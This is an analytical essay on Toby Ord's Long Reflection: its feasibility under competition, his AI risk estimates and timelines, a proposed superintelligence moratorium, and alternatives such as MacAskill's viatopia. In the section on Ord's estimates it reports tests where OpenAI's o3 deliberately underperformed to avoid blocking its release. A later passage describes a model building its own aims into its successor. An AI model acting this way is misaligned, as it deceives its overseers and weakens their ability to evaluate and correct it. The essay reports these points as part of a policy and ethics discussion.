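Arden Koehler raised the same doubt when she asked Ord whether the reflection would just look like politics. Besides setting the high standard for debate described earlier, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his strategy takes what he calls the perspective of humanity, describing what people would do if they coordinated and acted as a single agent. He accepted that coming anywhere close to this in reality would be a serious challenge, and that there would be fights over it. Asked whether market competition or intractably different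 values might prevent a reasonable reflection, he said that both worried him. A friendly conversation would not be enough, because people would also have to find the truth, or the closest thing to it.

This answers Koehler on what the reflection should be like, but not on how to bring it about. Ord describes a standard and hopes that a quiet period before anyone can act on the conclusions will give people time to meet it.

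### What feasibility would take

Assadi names three conditions that could allow humanity to choose its future in spite of competition. A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but lead somewhere nobody wants to go. States could instead coordinate strongly enough to restrain one another without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if none of these held. On that assumption, and setting aside earlier extinction or an AI takeover, the probabilities obey

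P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. Someone who put the three factors at 60%, 50% and 50% would have to accept at least a 15% chance of an evolutionary future. Getting that minimum below 1% with three equal factors would require about 79% confidence in each condition in turn. Meeting one of the conditions would not guarantee a good outcome, since a world government could also choose badly.

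A strong defensive advantage would help a shared Long Reflection least. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life because, for a long time, farmers could not cross the ocean to reach them. Similar protection might let a future group reflect in peace, but it would not stop the group's neighbours from sending ships to other galaxies. Groups would reflect separately, some of them only very briefly.

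Strong multilateral coordination comes closest to what Ord has in mind. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These successes are encouraging, but a group that left for another galaxy might gain far more than the day's catch a fisher could gain by cheating, and unlike the fisher, it might never have to face its neighbours again.

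Agreements of this kind also depend on trust. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could in theory skip the war and give that country 60% of what they would have fought over. But the stronger country might then use its gains to demand more. One proposed remedy is to have states deposit large sums that they lose if they break a treaty. This would be a weak deterrent for people who never intended to reclaim the deposit.

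Better technology for verifying agreements might help, unless deception improves too. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

A world government would reduce these problems, but it would bring back the danger of permanent entrenchment. It might also fail to last. Assadi notes that even a world government that ruled for a million years before breaking up would have covered only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. Whatever protected the reflection would have to outlast it, or competition could undo its conclusions as soon as people tried to act on them.

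The length of the reflection makes a large difference to all this. Suppose that 200 states could each take some irreversible step alone, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any century, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so in n centuries is

(1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ⁿ.

The chance that no state breaks ranks is 94% over a reflection of three centuries, but only 14% over one of 10,000 years. For the longer reflection to have a 94% chance too, each state's chance of breaking ranks would have to fall to about 1 in 330,000 per century.

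## Does the order still work if advanced AI comes first?

Ord's plan is to reduce existential risks first, so that humanity can then take its time deciding what future it wants. He estimates that AI is the largest of these risks. Advanced AI might arrive before safeguards are in place, and it could change who does the reflecting and how long the reflection takes.

### Ord's estimates from 2020 to 2026

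In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Unaligned AI is AI that does not reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. AI made up more than half of his total risk of 1 in 6. If the risks are independent, removing the AI risk would lower the total to about 7%. He also called the case for AI risk the most speculative of those for the major risks in the book, because experts disagreed about whether anyone would build such powerful systems and whether they would be dangerous.

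Ord repeated the 1 in 10 figure in February 2024 and gave reasons for both hope and worry. The leading systems of 2019 had been game-playing agents trained by trial and error, without any information about human values. Language models were not inherently agents, and they had been trained on about a trillion words of human writing, including a great deal about how people judge one another. But the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other, and Ord feared that they would push AI labs into riskier releases.

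By November 2025 Ord thought the case was "certainly less speculative now", as he said in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025). Some of the good news had also reversed, because developers had returned to trial-and-error training, this time on top of language models, which made the models behave more like agents. Ord described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score on a task would stop its release, and then did badly on purpose. He thought AI might turn out to be the worst thing humanity had ever done, but might also cause no catastrophe.

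In July 2026 Ord forecast when transformative AI will arrive but gave no new risk figure. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, gives Ord's median as 2038. By transformative AI, Ord means systems that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. In the transcript of the same interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. He is forecasting when such systems will exist, so his dates allow for governments deciding not to build them.

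In 2024 Ord expected the norms and institutions of existential security to take decades to build. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, this first phase of his three-phase plan will probably be unfinished, and the Long Reflection, which was supposed to last for centuries, will not have started.

### Choosing values before reflecting on them

Two readers raised versions of this problem with Ord in an online discussion in 2020. One asked whether humanity might have to lock some things in to become safe. A global system for policing dangerous technology might end in permanent totalitarianism, or in habits of caution that stifled free thought. Avoiding disastrously misaligned AI might also require choices that would be hard to reverse, so people would need at least some idea of what to value before reflecting on it.

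The other reader thought that aligned AI would leave little need for a Long Reflection. People could consult the superintelligence, so any remaining reflection would be quick. Most of the thinking about values would therefore have to happen before anyone built the AI. This reader had found nothing in the book to explain how aligned AI and the Long Reflection fitted together.

Ord does not seem to have replied to either reader, but some of his later remarks bear on their questions. The first reader's worry is most serious if AI develops the way Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined around 2000. He pictured a program that repeatedly rewrote its own code until it was superintelligent, perhaps within a day. Its programmers would have had to give it the right values before starting it, when it might not even understand English. If they left out something important, the future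 might lack it forever.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the process now looks more gradual. Thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems that take over more of the research over time, and people can watch the results and correct them. He compared this to growing an unfamiliar tree. A gardener who can check the leaves every day has a much better chance than one who must build a watering machine, switch it on and hope it works. The systems have also learned a great deal about human values from books. Ord said in 2024 that the challenge is now to make them care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it.

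This answer is fairly good as long as people can still correct their mistakes. Developers can start with a rough idea of good behaviour and improve it, so nobody has to settle ultimate values in advance. But Ord also describes how people could lose this opportunity once AI does much of the work of improving AI. A model with its own aims could build them into its successor, which could pass them on. If progress is fast, there might also be no smaller accidents to show people what to fix.

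It could also concentrate power. Ord cites a rough estimate by his colleague Tom Davidson that automation might produce five years of AI progress in one. A laboratory with a one-year lead could then be about five years ahead of its nearest rival, measured at the pace of progress before automation, and its owners might be able to decide much of the future by themselves. In that case even perfectly aligned AI would not protect the Long Reflection, because it would be aligned with people who had no need to consult anyone else.

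### Letting AI help with the reflection

Two years before the second reader's question came up, MacAskill offered an answer in the September 2018 podcast where he suggested reflecting for perhaps a million years. He proposed postponing the question of ultimate values until after advanced AI arrived. The AI would supply arguments about what is valuable, and humans would judge them.

How much time would this save? That depends on how much of the work is judging. Ord points out that AI does nothing to speed up the sleep, walks and holidays during which many scientists have had their breakthroughs, and that a researcher who hands over a task doesn't learn what doing it would have taught. Suppose a reflection would take T years without AI, a share h of that time goes on human thinking that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest s times faster. The reflection then takes

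T × (h + (1 − h)/s) years.

If T is 300 years, h is one third and s is 1,000, the reflection still takes about 100 years. If human thinking is only 1% of the work, it takes a little over three years. If people also hand over the judging, it takes less than four months, but they are then accepting the AI's verdict instead of reaching their own. So the second reader is right that AI could make the reflection short, but it can be very short only if people do very little of it.

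The quality of the help matters at least as much. Ord explains that training has improved AI fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and reinforce whatever worked. Answers in moral philosophy can't be checked this way. Developers can have one model grade another's answers, but Ord suspects this mostly removes the mistakes a grader can spot, which may leave answers that are vaguer and harder to fault but no truer. He also complains that current models write as if to persuade their user, and would rather have an AI that pointed out the greatest weaknesses in its own argument.

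This is a serious difficulty for MacAskill's proposal. Humans formally do the judging, but if they tend to side with the more persuasive argument, an AI that writes all the arguments can largely decide the result, even without intending to.

Wei Dai doubts that humanity can postpone the philosophical problems at all. The question of how persuasion differs from manipulation seems hard to put off. Developers who train an AI to give moral advice have to reward some kinds of argument over others, so they have to take a view on this question before the reflection begins. A partial answer may be enough, as it often is in law, though even that would take some philosophy beforehand. Developers could require the AI to present the best case on each side and to admit when it is unsure, without themselves knowing which side is right.

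RobertM, writing on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, doubts that humanity could stay safe for thousands of years while moral philosophy remained unsolved. A reply on the forum said that nobody is predicting how long the reflection will take, and that people mention such long periods to say how much time it would be worth spending on a decision this large.

That deals with the length but not the order. If humanity can become safe only by building a superintelligence that acts well in situations nobody foresaw, it has to solve some moral philosophy before it is safe. Ord's order still works if humanity can stay safe by not building superintelligence yet.

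### Making superintelligence wait

Ord now favours the second course. In the July 2026 interview he called for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning systems that completely dwarf human intellectual powers. He would let AI advance some way before it reached the limit. He does not know exactly where the limit should be, and mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a speed limit on annual progress, and a cap on the computing power that companies may use to automate AI research.

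Ord prefers the word "moratorium" because a pause suggests that development will resume when the time runs out. Under a moratorium, the ban stays until people decide there is a good case for lifting it. That case would have to meet the ordinary standards of evidence for imposing a large risk on strangers. Even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, more than died in the Second World War. Most people have not yet thought about the question, and Ord wants the discussion to spread far beyond Silicon Valley and the West. He thinks development should go ahead only if at least half the people on Earth favour it.

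This amounts to a Long Reflection about a single step, although Ord did not put it in these terms. Creating superintelligence is clearly the kind of irreversible step he wanted people to think through first, since he fears it could leave every later generation under the control of such systems. The moratorium would also be much narrower than the regime Hanson feared, because people could still change almost everything else.

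It would still need the United States and China to agree. Ord thinks this is credible in the long run, partly because trying to reach superintelligence first is more dangerous than supporters of that approach admit. If one country were about to gain the power to disarm the other, the other would have a strong reason to threaten to use its nuclear weapons before they became worthless. He also expects leaders to become more frightened as the systems become more capable. In early 2020 he cancelled a book tour because of Covid-19, about two weeks before the need to do so was obvious to everyone. People who worry about superintelligence today may be in a similar position, but years ahead rather than weeks.

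Each country would have to check that the other was complying. Ord's favourite precedent comes from the Cold War, when the two sides sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for spy planes to see. For AI, he imagines the United States and China each bringing a million advanced chips to Geneva, testing each other's chips to make sure they work, and then destroying them all. Better still, an international body could run the chips for humanitarian purposes while both countries watched. Neither would need to know how many chips the other had in total.

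That is also the scheme's main weakness, because matched cuts reduce both sides' capacity without showing how either side uses what is left. Ord's optimism also depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI went from impressive to overwhelmingly powerful within months, leaders might not have time to become frightened, let alone to negotiate. He thinks such a rapid jump is unlikely but credible.

Wiblin raised other ways a moratorium could backfire. Factories would keep making chips, so progress might leap ahead as soon as the ban ended. Many companies might also catch up with the leaders just below the limit, ready to race. Ord answered that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and governments could restrict those machines too. That would help with the chip problem, but it would make the moratorium broader and probably harder to agree on.

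### Could a halt become permanent?

In late 2026 people debated the opposite danger, that a halt might never end. Katja Grace, a researcher known for large surveys of AI experts, thought a permanent halt was unlikely. Nick Bostrom worried that restraint could become entrenched.

Ord's own remarks give some support to Bostrom. When Wiblin suggested that a moratorium would get harder to maintain over time, Ord leaned towards thinking that it would get easier, because people would get used to it and investors who had bet on unlimited progress would write off their losses. He gave the example of human cloning, which most researchers don't want to attempt, although nobody inspects every laboratory to stop them. Ord sees this as an advantage, and it is one when the banned technology is dangerous, but it would be a disadvantage if people later learned how to build superintelligence safely and hardly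 anyone was willing to consider it.

Much depends on how the chance of lifting the ban changes over time. If it is 10% in every decade, the chance that the ban is still in force is 35% after one century and 4% after three, and it eventually approaches zero. On assumptions like these, Grace is right. But if the chance starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each decade as people grow used to the ban, there is about a 36% chance that nobody ever lifts it, by the same arithmetic as for survival under a falling risk.

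As with a decision never to leave the Earth, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense only if later generations could not lift it and the best futures required superintelligence. Regular votes on whether to keep the ban could reduce this danger without bringing back the automatic restart that Ord dislikes, if people took a real interest in the question each time.

### Giving up the fixed order

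Other proponents have changed the plan itself. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former colleague of Ord's at Oxford, proposed aiming for good reflective governance, roughly a world whose institutions make decisions well and keep thinking about what they should aim for. This keeps Ord's concern with safety and reflection, but doesn't require safety to be achieved before reflection begins. Such institutions could start work while the risks were still high, and reducing those risks would presumably be among the first things they did. Humanity could also start to achieve its potential before the reflection ended.

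MacAskill set out his version, viatopia, in a January 2026 essay. Viatopia is a halfway stage in which people may not know which future is best, but society is well placed to reach one nearly that good. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. He and Ord had both promoted the Long Reflection, which he now treats as one possible form of viatopia.

MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed things, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other goals are. Whatever future a society preferred, it might likewise want wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer its future, including open options, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, and debates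 in which better arguments tend to win. He calls the list provisional.

MacAskill keeps most of Ord's first two phases, but as a list of features that a society could acquire in any order or all at once. He drops the requirement that humanity finish becoming safe, then stop and reflect before it takes major irreversible steps. This suits a world in which AI forces many large decisions within a few years, but it gives less guidance about them. MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. He says that solving urgent problems one at a time can't settle this. But two people who accepted his whole list could still disagree, because speed helps with some items and hurts others. Ord's ordering favours slowing down, since it puts safety ahead of the benefits of faster progress.

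Readers of the essay questioned this vagueness. One asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different choices than tackling the most urgent problems, since both would involve pursuing many of the same goods. The same reader suggested that competitive markets might be the best route, if governments broke up monopolies and taxed activities that harm others. Another replied that a market can be efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, even if one person flourishes and 8 billion are miserable. A good outcome would therefore depend largely on redistribution, and somebody would have to decide how much to redistribute.

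MacAskill's list also includes enough stability that nobody could easily overturn viatopia once it existed. This is sensible protection against a coup, but it raises again some of what the first reader asked Ord about in 2020. While superintelligence was arriving, and before most of the reflection had taken place, the people setting up viatopia would have to decide which of its structures to make hard to change.
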